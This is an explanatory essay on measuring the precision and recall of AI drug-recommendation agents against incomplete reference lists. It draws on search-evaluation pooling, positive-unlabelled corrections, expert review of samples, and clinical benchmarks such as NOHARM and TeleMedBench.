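Agent B recommended three of the four drugs known to be appropriate, plus a harmful one. If B ranked the harmful drug first and reviewers had judged it harmful, each of the three appropriate drugs would earn 1 − 1/4, so bpref would be (3 × 0.75)/4, or 0.56. If nobody had reviewed the harmful drug, bpref would be 0.75. It would also be 0.75 if reviewers had rejected the drug but B had ranked it last. Not penalizing a bad result in last place is reasonable for a person who reads search results from the top and stops after finding something useful, but it is unsuitable for a patient who will take all four drugs B recommended.

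Pooling can be unfair to a new search system that finds relevant documents outside the pool. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the example of a pool built only by systems that match exact words. Such a pool would be biased against a system that matches by meaning, because that system would find relevant documents that use different words. Researchers can test for this by treating an old system as if it were new. They remove the relevant documents that only one participant found, score that participant's systems again, and see how much the results change.

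In practice, the bias has often been small. *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (2023) examined 58 systems that had not contributed to the pool in TREC-8, a round of a long-running search competition. The study compared ways of choosing which documents to judge and found similar results for these systems and for contributors, which suggested no strong bias against outsiders. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) tested 24 student systems, none of which had contributed to the pool. The organisers enlarged the pool five documents at a time, from 20 per query to at least 100, and by the end most additions changed the scores by less than 0.5%. Scores that depended on finding a single relevant document settled sooner than scores that depended on finding many. Likewise, an incomplete drug list probably distorts precision and recall more than it distorts a check of whether the agent recommended at least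 one appropriate drug.

The bias may be larger with drug lists, because a search pool combines the results of many systems, while a prescription record has the choices of only one medical team. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* explains that the critical question is whether the judged relevant documents are a random sample of all the relevant ones. Prescriptions are not a random sample of appropriate drugs, because doctors have habits and hospitals have preferred drugs.

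Unlisted drugs that a capable agent recommends are also probably correct more often than unjudged documents are relevant. Most documents in a large collection have nothing to do with a given query, so assuming that an unjudged document is irrelevant will usually be right. The agent, however, picks each drug for a particular patient. GPT-5 judged about 87% of RareLens's recommended treatments to be appropriate. Even if that figure is too high, counting every unlisted drug as wrong could mislabel most of them.

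Two practices from search evaluation would still help. One is to report how much of each system's output nobody has judged. In the invented example, 5 of A's 8 drugs are unlisted, compared with 1 of B's 4. Such a large difference suggests that the gap in their scores may come from the incomplete list. The other practice is pooling. An evaluator could combine the recommendations of several agents and doctors for each patient, remove duplicates, and have clinicians judge every drug in the pool without knowing who proposed it. The resulting list would include rejected drugs as well as accepted ones. If a new agent recommended drugs outside the pool, clinicians would need to judge those drugs before the evaluator compared that agent with the others.

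### What each rule rewards

Developers often choose between versions of an agent by their scores, so a scoring rule also influences which drugs future agents recommend. If unlisted drugs count as wrong, an agent scores best by predicting what the doctors prescribed.

The formula for F1 shows how strong this incentive is. With L matches, R recommendations and K drugs on the list, F1 equals 2L ÷ (R + K). Adding one more drug, with probability *q* of being on the list, gives an expected score of 2(L + *q*) ÷ (R + K + 1). This is higher than the current F1 only if *q* is greater than L ÷ (R + K), which is half the current F1. The best version of RareAgents has an F1 of 0.56, so *q* must exceed 0.28 for another drug to raise its expected score.

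If every listed drug is appropriate, *q* is the probability that the drug is appropriate multiplied by its listing rate. The rarely used drug in the earlier example had a listing rate of 0.25, so an agent certain that the patient needed it would still lower its expected score by recommending it. Adding a routine laxative with a 40% chance of being in the record would raise the expected score. The rule therefore most strongly discourages recommending appropriate drugs that doctors seldom use, which may be the drugs they most want advice about.

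Counting unlisted drugs as right creates the opposite incentive, which is to recommend too many drugs. An agent that recommended all 122 entries on the MIMIC-IV-Ext-Rare menu to every patient would have a precision of 1 and an observed recall of 1. Leaving unlisted drugs out of the calculation would give it the same scores. Evaluators would notice an agent that extreme, but counting unlisted drugs as right would also favour an agent that added three or four unnecessary drugs to each plan.

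Language models may already tend to recommend more than doctors do. In a 2026 paper in the journal *NEJM AI*, Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues gave 24 AI systems 200 clinical notes from real outpatient and emergency visits and compared their plans with those of the treating doctors. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026), the tests and referrals in the AI plans would cost an average of $314 per visit at Medicare rates, compared with $97 for the doctors' plans. The AI systems also recommended nearly twice as many new medications. Systems built for medicine recommended at least as much as general-purpose chatbots.

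Much of the extra cost came from the two-thirds of visits in which the doctor ordered no tests. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that the 20 general-purpose models in the study added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, depending on the model. The most common additions were routine blood tests. Asking the models to keep costs down reduced the extra cost but did not eliminate it.

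In this comparison, the doctor's plan serves as the reference list, and the extra tests and drugs are the unlisted items. Counting them all as wrong would be a mistake because nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included orders that the doctor had omitted, but if they all counted as right, a blood panel for almost every patient would count as good care. The cost figures measure how much the models added to the doctors' plans, but not how much of it was unnecessary.

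A study that looked specifically for unnecessary tests found far fewer. The Hebrew article *Language Models Only Rarely Recommend Unnecessary Tests* (Blizovsky, 2026) reports on Israeli research in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which six commercial models recommended unnecessary tests in only 5.4% of cases. The errors were concentrated on questions that also divide doctors. The two studies used different cases, but it probably also matters that they counted different things, since tests that one doctor did not order are much more common than tests that are clearly unnecessary.

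An evaluation can avoid rewarding excess by scoring it separately. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared language models with doctors on decisions about self-care, clinic visits, and tests or referrals. It measured harm, meaning care that a system wrongly recommended or withheld, separately from "overburden", meaning unnecessary escalation. Doctors had low rates of both, and most of the models had higher rates of overburden, though the models varied. An evaluation of drug recommendations could likewise distinguish drugs that endanger the patient from those that only add cost and inconvenience.

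Replacing a list with human graders may not remove the advantage of long answers. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, graders scored answers from models and local clinicians from 1 to 5 on several qualities. General practitioners averaged 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but 3.38 for not omitting important information. The graders appeared to prefer the models' comprehensive answers to the clinicians' shorter ones. Some of the omissions were presumably real failings, but a scoring system that penalises omissions more heavily than excess will favour longer answers.

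Counting unlisted drugs as right causes another problem for rare diseases. An agent might suggest an old drug that nobody has tried for the patient's disease, so whether the drug is right is undetermined. If an evaluator counts it as right, a doctor who sees only the final accuracy figure may think the drug has been validated. If someone later builds a new reference list from the agent's accepted recommendations, the drug will be listed as correct, and other agents will get credit for recommending it. Evaluators can prevent this by reporting undetermined drugs separately and keeping them off future lists until there is evidence that they work.

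## Can statistics correct for an incomplete list?

If a reference list omitted appropriate drugs at random, an evaluator who knew what share of them it contained could estimate true precision by dividing observed precision by that share. But real lists omit some kinds of drugs much more than others, so the corrected score can be less accurate than the original. A more reliable method is to have experts review a random sample of the unlisted drugs. This takes more work but requires no assumption about how the list was made.

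### Known positives and unknowns

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of data "positive and unlabelled" because some items definitely belong to a category and the rest may or may not. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked with a specialised database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. Nobody had compiled a list of proteins that are not involved, so they used 4,906 records drawn at random from a general protein database, leaving out any that were already in the specialised one. They checked these records by hand and found that 348 (7%) belonged in the specialised database.

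In a drug evaluation, the listed drugs are the known positives and all other drugs are unlabelled. Elkan and Noto write *c* for the probability that a positive item is labelled, which for drugs is the listing rate. They assume that *c* is the same for every positive item, and call this "selected completely at random". For drugs, this means that an appropriate drug is equally likely to be listed whichever drug it is and whoever the patient is. This would be true if, for example, every patient had two equally good options and the doctor tossed a coin to choose between them. The listing rate would then be 0.5.

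### How the correction works

Suppose that the list contains no inappropriate drugs. A recommended drug can then match the list only if it is appropriate and also happens to be listed, so:

observed precision = true precision × the share of the agent's appropriate drugs that are on the list

If listing is random, it does not depend on what the agent recommends, and that share is simply *c*. Therefore:

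true precision = observed precision ÷ *c*

Observed recall needs no correction under the same assumption, because the listed drugs are then a random sample of all the appropriate ones. An agent that recommends 70% of the listed drugs should recommend about 70% of all the appropriate drugs.

Suppose an agent makes 800 recommendations for a large group of patients, and 300 of them are on the patients' reference lists. Its observed precision is 0.375. Its true precision is 0.75 if *c* is 0.5, and 0.94 if *c* is 0.4. Any *c* below 0.375 gives a precision above 1, which is impossible. For a single patient, a result above 1 can happen by chance, but over hundreds of patients it means that the evaluator has the wrong *c* or that one of the assumptions is false.

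The corrected score is very sensitive to *c*. Lowering *c* from 0.5 to 0.4 makes an agent that seemed wrong a quarter of the time seem almost always right. The correction also can't change how agents rank on precision, because it divides all their scores by the same number.

### Estimating the listing rate from the list itself

Estimating *c* requires an assumption beyond the list itself. In the example, 300 matches could mean that 600 of the agent's drugs were appropriate and half of those were listed, or that only 300 were appropriate and all were listed. Bekker and Davis (2018), in their survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, explain that a shortage of labels can always mean either few positives or a low labelling rate.

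Elkan and Noto in effect assume that an item's recorded features are enough to determine whether it is positive. They train a classifier to predict which items have labels. If an item is certain to be positive, the only uncertainty is whether somebody labelled it, so the classifier's output should equal *c*. They estimate *c* by averaging the output over items known to be positive. In a simulation where 20% of the positives had labels, the estimate was 0.193 from 20 labelled examples.

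A patient's record is seldom enough to determine whether a drug is appropriate. Suppose metoprolol is right for 80% of patients with certain diagnosis codes, and wrong for the rest because of allergies or other facts missing from the codes. If the true listing rate is 0.5, metoprolol will be on the list for 40% of these patients, and a well-trained classifier will output 0.4. An evaluator who took 0.4 as the listing rate would report a precision of 0.94 instead of 0.75. This error always makes the agent look better than it is, because missing information about patients can only lower the estimate of *c*.

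Other researchers have extended the correction to labels that are sometimes wrong. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, show that an evaluator then needs two proportions: the share of unlabelled items that are positive and the share of labelled items that are really negative. Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019), in *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*, give an example in which a tenth of the items have labels, a quarter of those labels are wrong, and half of the unlabelled items are positive. The best F1 a simple classifier can reach is 0.77, but it appears to be 0.30 when measured against the labels. Accuracy measured against the labels can instead look too high. A classifier that rejects every item scores 0.90, because 90% of the items have no label, while the best true accuracy is 0.86.

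Ramola and colleagues then tested their corrections on 14 biomedical data sets with complete labels, some of which they hid. When they used the true proportions, the corrected scores were almost exactly right. When they estimated the proportions from the data, the corrected scores were slightly too high. They chose which labels to hide at random, so they did not test how well the corrections work when labels are not missing at random.

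Jain and colleagues note that a corrected score above 1, which is an impossible value, suggests a problem with the analysis, such as a false assumption. Evaluators get few other warnings, yet in their own experiments Jain and colleagues set such scores to 1. Both papers recommend publishing the corrected and uncorrected scores together. For a drug evaluation, this would at least show readers how much of a high score comes from the correction.

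### Why drug lists are not random samples

In practice, positives are rarely labeled at random. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) gives two common reasons: some positives are easier to obtain, and some are more obviously positive. In healthcare, doctors are more likely to diagnose severe cases of a disease than mild ones. Kumar and Lambert (2024), in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, warn that this leads to poor estimates of how many undiagnosed patients have the disease.

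Prescriptions have similar biases. Doctors presumably choose cheap and familiar drugs more often than equally good alternatives, and they mostly choose from what the hospital pharmacy stocks. An agent trained on their prescriptions learns the same preferences, so the drugs it recommends are more likely to be on the list than other appropriate drugs.

To see how this affects the scores, let *c* be the listing rate for all appropriate drugs, and let *k* be the listing rate for the appropriate drugs that a particular agent recommends. If the list contains no inappropriate drugs, then:

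observed precision = true precision × *k*

observed recall = true recall × *k* ÷ *c*

The random-listing assumption means that *k* equals *c*. The table shows two invented agents for which *k* and *c* differ. Half of the appropriate drugs are common and have a listing rate of 0.7, and the other half are uncommon and have a listing rate of 0.3, so *c* is 0.5. The first agent recommends all of the common appropriate drugs and none of the uncommon ones, and the second does the opposite. Each agent also recommends some inappropriate drugs.

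| | Agent that favours common drugs | Agent that favours uncommon drugs |
|---|---|---|
| True precision | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Observed precision | 0.60 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| Corrected precision | 0.42 ÷ 0.5 = 0.84 | 0.27 ÷ 0.5 = 0.54 |
| True recall | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Observed recall | 0.50 × 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 0.70 | 0.50 × 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.30 |

Observed precision is too low for both agents. This always happens when a list omits appropriate drugs that the agent recommends and contains no wrong ones, as *Imperfect gold standard gene sets yield inaccurate evaluation* explains for lists of disease-causing genes. The correction raises the first agent's score too much and the second agent's too little, leaving the worse agent 0.30 ahead. Observed recall, which supposedly needs no correction, is too high for the agent that favours common drugs and too low for the other.

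Tian and Ekstrand (2020), in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, found the same pattern in simulated shopping data. They generated a complete list of the items each user liked, then simulated which of those items the user had bought. When purchases were a random sample of the liked items, observed recall was correct on average. When users bought popular items more often, observed recall was too high. Observed precision was generally too low, and the shortfall was larger for a perfect recommender than for one that suggested the most popular items to everyone.

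This sometimes reversed the ranking. In their most realistic simulation, based on sales of video games, observed recall put the perfect recommender ahead of the popularity-based one in only 5% of runs, but precision ranked the two correctly every time. In one simulation based on film ratings, both precision and recall ranked them wrongly in every run. Other simulations produced no reversals, so the risk of one depends on how people's preferences relate to their purchases. No one seems to have run a similar simulation for prescriptions, where the listing rates of different drugs are mostly unknown.

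### Giving each drug its own listing rate

An evaluator could try to fix this by dividing each match by that drug's listing rate. A match on a drug with a listing rate of 0.25 would then count as four matches, because the list omits the drug in three out of four cases where it is appropriate. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* explains that existing methods for biased labels either need such individual rates or make restrictive assumptions about how labelling works.

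Estimating the individual listing rates is difficult. *On Missing Labels, Long-tails and Propensities in Extreme Multi-label Classification* (Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2022) examines a formula that researchers often use when a system has to choose among many thousands of tags or products. The formula assigns lower listing rates to items that appear less often in the data. On two large data sets, it gave one system a corrected precision of 197% and 326% for its top suggestion, although precision cannot exceed 100%. Researchers usually divide such results by the highest score any system could have achieved, which reduced these figures to 31% and 30%. The rescaled figures look plausible, but they no longer estimate precision, and the rescaling hides the formula's error.

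How often a drug appears in prescription records is also a poor guide to its listing rate. An orphan drug may appear rarely because few people have the disease, even though doctors prescribe it to every patient who does, so its listing rate would be close to 1. Another drug may appear just as rarely because doctors overlook it, and its listing rate might be 0.1. A formula based on frequency would treat the two drugs alike and give the agent far too much credit for recommending the orphan drug.

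No correction is possible for a drug with a listing rate of zero. Hospital records from before 2015 contain no prescriptions for sacubitril–valsartan, the newer heart failure drug, and a hospital's records may never mention a drug that its pharmacy doesn't stock. Similarly, Tian and Ekstrand point out that shoppers' purchase histories contain no information about whether they would have liked items they never had the chance to see.

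### Reviewing a random sample of unlisted drugs

Schultheis and colleagues recommend collecting at least a small data set in which people judge randomly chosen items. In their example, which uses data from Yahoo, 5,400 users each rated ten random items as well as items they had chosen themselves. A model trained only on the users' own choices, without any correction, made a correct top suggestion 61% of the time. The standard formula for listing rates raised this to 66%, and measuring each item's listing rate using the random ratings raised it to 74%.

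The evaluator can randomly sample the AI's unlisted drug recommendations and ask experts whether each was appropriate for the patient. This estimates *a*, the share of unlisted recommendations that are appropriate and the missing quantity in the earlier formula for true precision.

The agent with 800 recommendations had 300 listed drugs and 500 unlisted ones. Suppose that experts review 100 of the unlisted drugs and accept 60. The estimate of *a* is 0.6, so about 300 of the 500 unlisted drugs are appropriate, and precision is (300 + 300)/800 = 0.75. Because the experts saw only a sample, this estimate has a margin of error:

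1.96 × (500/800) × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) = 0.06

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.69 to 0.81. Without the review, the evaluator would know only that precision was between 0.375 and 1.

The review also found that about 300 of the agent's 600 appropriate drugs were on the list. This gives *k*, the listing rate for this agent's recommendations. Using it to correct another agent's score would require the random-listing assumption again, so each agent needs its own sample.

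The interval assumes that all 300 listed drugs are appropriate. The evaluator can check this by sampling them too. If experts accept 47 of 50 listed drugs, the estimated number of appropriate listed drugs falls from 300 to 282, and precision falls to 0.73. If the experts reject 30 of the 100 unlisted drugs and cannot decide on 10, precision is between 0.75 and 0.81 before allowing for sampling error. The interval also does not account for the experts' mistakes, which a larger sample would not remove.

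Reviewing a sample of apparent errors can show that many are faults in the answer key. In *Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction*, Vedula, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find medication names in hospital notes. Two medical students reviewed a random sample of 116 cases in which a model had marked something as a medication and the answer key had not. The model was right in 63% of these cases, partly right in 13% and wrong in 24%. Counting only the fully correct cases as correct would raise the model's precision from 0.89 to about 0.96. Experts reviewing treatment recommendations would probably leave more cases undetermined, because it is much harder to decide whether a patient should take a drug than whether a note mentions it.

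A very small sample gives only a rough answer. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* describes a model that picks out the pathology reports hospitals must send to a cancer registry.

In the 2026 paper, the model selected 25,448 reports that the answer key marked as not reportable. The researchers read 30 of these disputed reports and found that the key was wrong about 9. If the 30 were a simple random sample, the key could be wrong about 17% to 48% of all the disputed reports, or roughly 4,000 to 12,000. But the researchers took ten reports from each of three test sets, so 9 out of 30 is a fair estimate of the overall share only if the three sets had similar numbers of disputed reports.

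The main drawback of a larger sample is the time experts need to review it. In *A chart review process aided by natural language processing* (2025), trained annotators searched patients' records for evidence of suicidal behaviour, with software highlighting the relevant passages. The median review took 7 minutes. At that speed, 100 reviews would take about 12 hours. Deciding whether a drug suits a patient with a rare disease would surely take longer. An automated judge can reduce the number of expert reviews needed, as long as experts check a random sample of its verdicts.

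Having experts review the agent's unlisted drugs does not measure recall, because they never see appropriate drugs that both the list and the agent missed. Pooling the recommendations of several agents and doctors would help find those drugs.

### Sampling dangerous drugs more heavily

A simple random sample may include few of the drugs most likely to cause serious harm. Suppose 50 of the 500 unlisted drugs are high-risk, perhaps because software has flagged an interaction or because a small error in the dose could be fatal. A random sample of 100 would include about 10 of them. If experts rejected 6 of those 10, the evaluator would estimate that 30 of the 50 were inappropriate, but the true number could plausibly be from 15 to 45.

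The evaluator can instead have the experts review all 50 high-risk drugs and a random 50 of the other 450. Suppose they accept 20 of the high-risk drugs and 31 of the other 50. The evaluator then knows that the experts reject exactly 30 high-risk drugs, and can check which patients would have received them.

To estimate precision, the evaluator has to weight each reviewed drug by the number of unlisted drugs it represents. Each high-risk drug counts once, and each of the others counts nine times because the experts reviewed one in nine. The estimated number of appropriate unlisted drugs is therefore 20 + (31 × 9) = 299, and precision is (300 + 299)/800, or 0.75. Without the weights, the evaluator would apply the sample's 51% acceptance rate to all the unlisted drugs and get a precision of 0.69, which is too low because high-risk drugs make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the unlisted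 drugs.

This design gives a slightly less certain estimate of overall precision. Its 95% interval is about 0.67 to 0.82, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for the simple random sample, because the experts reviewed fewer of the ordinary drugs. This tradeoff seems worthwhile when the main concern is safety.

Each reviewed drug is weighted by one divided by its chance of selection, which is the same arithmetic as dividing by a listing rate. But the evaluator sets the selection chances and knows them exactly, whereas listing rates depend on the habits of doctors and hospitals. Every unlisted drug must have some chance of selection, however safe it looks. If the experts reviewed only the high-risk drugs, the evaluator could not use weighting to estimate how many of the other 450 were wrong.

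## Can specialists write down every acceptable treatment in advance?

Experts who review an agent's unlisted drugs have to repeat the review for each new agent. Specialists could instead do most of the work once, before anyone tests an agent, by rating a long list of things a doctor might do for each patient. The list includes harmful options as well as good ones, and it can record that two drugs are equally acceptable. An evaluator can then look up whether a recommendation is right, wrong or doubtful, as long as it is on the list.

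### How NOHARM built its catalogue

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built a catalogue of this kind in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) and enlarged the study in 2026. They started with 16,399 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. Physicians narrowed these down to 149 promising cases, specialists reviewed them, and the team kept 100, ten from each of ten specialties. The team also made 1,000 variants by changing details that should not affect the advice, and every model scored lower on the variants than on the original cases.

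For each case, the team asked eight language models to suggest appropriate and inappropriate actions, which produced 17,278 suggestions in total. Physicians merged the duplicates with the help of two language models, leaving 4,249 options, or about 42 per case. These include tests, procedures, advice and referrals as well as drugs.

Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every option without seeing each other's scores, for a total of 12,747 ratings. They used a nine-point scale that combines the RAND/UCLA method, a standard procedure for expert panels, with the World Health Organization's levels of harm.

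| Rating | Verdict | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Appropriate | Severe if the agent omits it |
| 8 | Appropriate | Moderate if the agent omits it |
| 7 | Appropriate | Mild if the agent omits it |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | No harm level |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Mild if the agent recommends it |
| 2 | Inappropriate | Moderate if the agent recommends it |
| 1 | Inappropriate | Severe if the agent recommends it |

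An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. If they rated an action 9, 9 and 8, omitting it would be a moderate error.

The catalogue also records which options are alternatives to each other. An agent that picks one of two equivalent antibiotics is not penalized for leaving out the other, and one that picks an acceptable but second-best drug is penalized only by the difference between the two harm levels. This solves the problem with carvedilol and metoprolol in the heart failure example.

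The three physicians' ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time for the options they considered appropriate or inappropriate. This agreement is high, but the figure excludes the uncertain options, where disagreement is likely to be greatest. For example, ratings of 2, 5 and 8 average 5, so an option that split the physicians this way would probably be classed as uncertain. The team also dropped any case that one of its specialists rejected, which may have removed some of the most contested cases.

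### Severe errors and omissions

Wu and colleagues report mainly on 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The systems made at least one error that could cause severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, with the clinical tools having the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have carried the same risk in 37% of cases, so the worst system's rate was only about a third lower.

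Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so an agent that makes only high-confidence recommendations can have high precision and still be unsafe. In the 2025 version of the study, the safest models fell between the most and least cautious. GPT-5, which recommended few doubtful actions, became safer when a new prompt led it to recommend more of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already less selective, became less safe after a similar change.

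The 2026 version adds a randomised study of 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six of the original 100 cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The physicians scored higher when allowed to use AI, but with GPT-5.4's help they still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left out appropriate actions that it had suggested. Adding all of its recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced a higher score than either the physicians or the model achieved.

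### Recommendations outside the catalogue

To score a plan, one language model picks out its actions and matches them to the catalogue, and another checks the result. The matches agreed with those of three physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.80, compared with 0.78). Matching is presumably easier for a model than judging a treatment, because the specialists have already decided which options are appropriate.

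Some actions will match nothing in the catalogue, and the paper gives no separate rule for them. It defines precision as the share of "rubric-matched recommendations" that experts rated appropriate, weighted by severity. An action outside the catalogue therefore seems to have no effect on precision, whether it would help or harm the patient.

The earlier example of agents A and B shows how this could affect scores. Agent A recommended seven appropriate drugs and one wrong one, and agent B recommended three appropriate drugs and one harmful one. Suppose a catalogue contains all the appropriate drugs and B's harmful drug, but nobody thought of A's wrong drug. If all errors have the same weight, B's precision is correctly scored as 3/4, but A's is scored as 7/7 instead of 7/8 because its wrong drug isn't counted. The catalogue still ranks the two agents correctly, which the original four-drug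 list could not do.

If an agent recommends a suitable antibiotic that isn't in the catalogue and leaves out the ones that are, it gets no credit for its choice and a penalty for the omissions.

The scoring therefore counts a harmful recommendation only if the catalogue includes it, but counts an omission whenever the plan contains neither a required action nor any listed alternative to it. As a result, the 80% figure may overstate the share of severe errors that are omissions. The size of the overstatement depends on how many harmful recommendations the catalogue missed. It may have missed few, because the team deliberately asked for inappropriate suggestions, but newer models may make mistakes that the original eight did not suggest.

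The comparison with physicians has a similar problem. Because language models supplied the options, the catalogue may be more likely to omit a doctor's unusual but sound suggestion than a model's. This could explain some of the models' lead. The combined plans also had an advantage, because each extra action could raise the score if it matched an appropriate option but did not lower the score if it matched no option.

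New systems will keep making recommendations that are not in the catalogue. NOHARM is part of ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, which developers can enter by giving the organisers access to their system. The system must return a plan of at least 50 characters in ordinary text, and it can recommend anything. As with unjudged documents in search evaluation, such a leaderboard should report the share of each system's recommendations that matched nothing in the catalogue.

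### Checking additions against the patient's case

*TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks recommendations even when they are missing from the reference answer. It tests agents in simulated online consultations based on 996 cases, 579 from published case reports and teaching materials and 417 from real online consultations in China. Language models drafted a reference answer for each case, and at least two physicians reviewed it together. Each reference answer covers six areas of care, including diagnosis, drugs and follow-up.

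In each area, the reference either sets a target or marks the area as not applicable. For example, 260 of the 579 published cases have no target for drugs. In these cases, an agent is not penalized for recommending no drug. If it recommends one, a language model checks the drug against the patient information the agent had. The consultation fails if the check finds a substantive error; otherwise, the extra drug carries no penalty. The same check applies when an agent adds a drug to a required treatment.

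This can catch a harmful drug that nobody anticipated, which the NOHARM formula seems to ignore. It also does not treat every addition as a mistake. But it depends on the language model recognising errors, and passing the check does not show that a drug would help the patient.

The rules are stricter when an agent replaces a required drug than when it adds an unlisted one. An unlisted addition passes unless the judge finds an error, but a replacement fails if the reference does not allow it and its "equivalence cannot be reliably confirmed". For a rare disease, there may be too little evidence for the judge to confirm equivalence, even when the replacement is sound.

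All but three of the model configurations passed on drugs in fewer than half of the published cases that had a drug target. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their references cannot include every reasonable alternative, so some of the answers marked as failures may be acceptable treatments. When they scored the same consultations three times for four models, the verdict on drugs stayed the same in 94% to 97% of cases. This consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were correct, because a judge with an incomplete reference can make the same mistake every time.

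The score for drugs also excludes the 260 cases without a drug target. If an agent recommends a dangerous drug in one of them, this lowers its pass rate for clinical decisions as a whole but not its score for drugs. Readers therefore need both figures to judge how safely an agent prescribes.

### Scoring with written criteria

HealthBench, a set of medical tests from OpenAI, uses written criteria instead of a catalogue of options. Each criterion describes something that an answer might contain and is worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model decides which criteria the answer meets. The score for a case is:

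score = points earned, including negative points ÷ the sum of all the positive points available

The man described earlier has kidney disease and atrial fibrillation and already takes diltiazem. An invented set of criteria for his case might give 8 points for recommending an anticoagulant, 5 for checking his kidney function and 3 for explaining the signs of bleeding, and take away 9 for adding a beta-blocker, which is dangerous in combination with diltiazem. An answer that met all four criteria would score (8 + 5 + 3 − 9)/16, or 0.44. A harmless answer that only checked his kidney function would score 5/16, or 0.31. The scores alone do not show which answer contained the dangerous combination, so an evaluator should also report how often each agent loses points for harm.

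Criteria can be broader than catalogue options. Several drugs would meet the criterion "Recommends an anticoagulant at a dose suitable for his kidney function", including one that the writer had not thought of. A negative criterion could cover any drug that is unsafe in severe kidney disease. But broader criteria leave more of the medical judgement to the grader, who has to know which drugs meet the description. If the criteria name specific drugs, recommending a drug that none of them mentions has no effect on the score, as in NOHARM.

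Experts still take a long time to write criteria. In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, de Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026) had a language model write them instead. They used 72 cases from a private cancer clinic in Curitiba, Brazil, 18 from each of the four stages of the disease. The model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, received each case summary and the clinic's treatment decisions, and could search the web and the medical literature. The systems under test received only the case summary.

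Gemini was instructed to cover recommended treatments, alternatives and treatments to avoid. It produced 1,147 criteria, with a median of 15 per case. The best system scored 0.594. It used Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to create and direct a team of agents, and another agent checked their claims.

This method takes far less specialist time than NOHARM, but the criteria are based on one clinic's decisions. Some of those decisions came from meetings about complex cases without a clear guideline, and another group of specialists might have chosen differently. The literature search could add alternatives that the clinic did not use, but only those that Gemini 3.5 Flash found and selected. Gemini 3.5 Flash was also one of the models tested, so its criteria may have favoured answers like its own, although a different model got the top score.

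De Almeida and colleagues argue that criteria written from the case alone, without a trusted reference, would add nothing to the evaluation. This is a serious limitation for rare diseases, because a model can be given a clinic's decisions only if a clinic has treated a similar patient. If the disease has no established treatment, those decisions may have been experiments.

### Estimating how many options are missing

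High agreement between raters, as in NOHARM, does not show that a catalogue is complete, because raters judge only the options in front of them. The overlap between lists that experts write separately is a better indication. Biologists use this idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a later catch have marks.

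Suppose one expert lists six acceptable treatments for a patient and another lists five, with three on both lists. Together they have named eight. The first expert named three of the second expert's five, or 60%. If this expert also named 60% of all the acceptable treatments, the total is 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10. The general formula is:

estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ number on both lists

The estimate suggests that the experts missed two treatments, but it is very rough because their lists are so short. If the lists had two treatments in common instead of three, the estimated total would be 15, and with four in common it would be 7.5. An evaluator would get a more stable estimate by combining results from many similar cases.

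The formula assumes that a treatment on one expert's list is no more likely than any other to be on the second expert's list. This assumption fails when experts have similar training, because they tend to remember and overlook the same treatments. Suppose a patient has 20 acceptable treatments, ten familiar and ten obscure. Each expert has a 50% chance of listing each familiar treatment and a 5% chance of listing each obscure one. On average, each expert lists 5.5 treatments, and about 2.5 appear on both lists. The formula then gives an estimate of about 12 acceptable treatments instead of 20. Common drugs distort the statistical corrections discussed earlier for the same reason.

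Choosing experts from different hospitals and specialties reduces this problem, but can create the opposite one. If a surgeon lists mostly operations and an oncologist lists mostly drugs, their lists will share little, and the estimate will be too high. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as the same treatment. Two experts who name the same drug at different doses agree only if the catalogue leaves out doses. Finally, the evaluator must remove wrong suggestions before the calculation, or the estimate will include unacceptable treatments.

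The eight models used for NOHARM allow a similar check. The team received about four suggestions for every option in the final catalogue, so the models must have often repeated each other or themselves. This may mean that they had few new options left to suggest. But language models learn from much of the same text, so they probably miss some of the same options. It would help to know how many appropriate options came from only one model, because if many did, a ninth model would probably have added more.

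### Why rare diseases strain the method

NOHARM needed about 127 ratings per case. At one minute each, that is just over two hours of physicians' time, not counting the work of choosing cases and merging options. This is feasible for 100 cases from busy specialties. For a rare disease, a country may have only a few specialists, and an evaluator would need three of them for each case. Those specialists may also have trained together or work at the same centre, which would make their lists overlap more and cause capture-recapture to miss more treatments.

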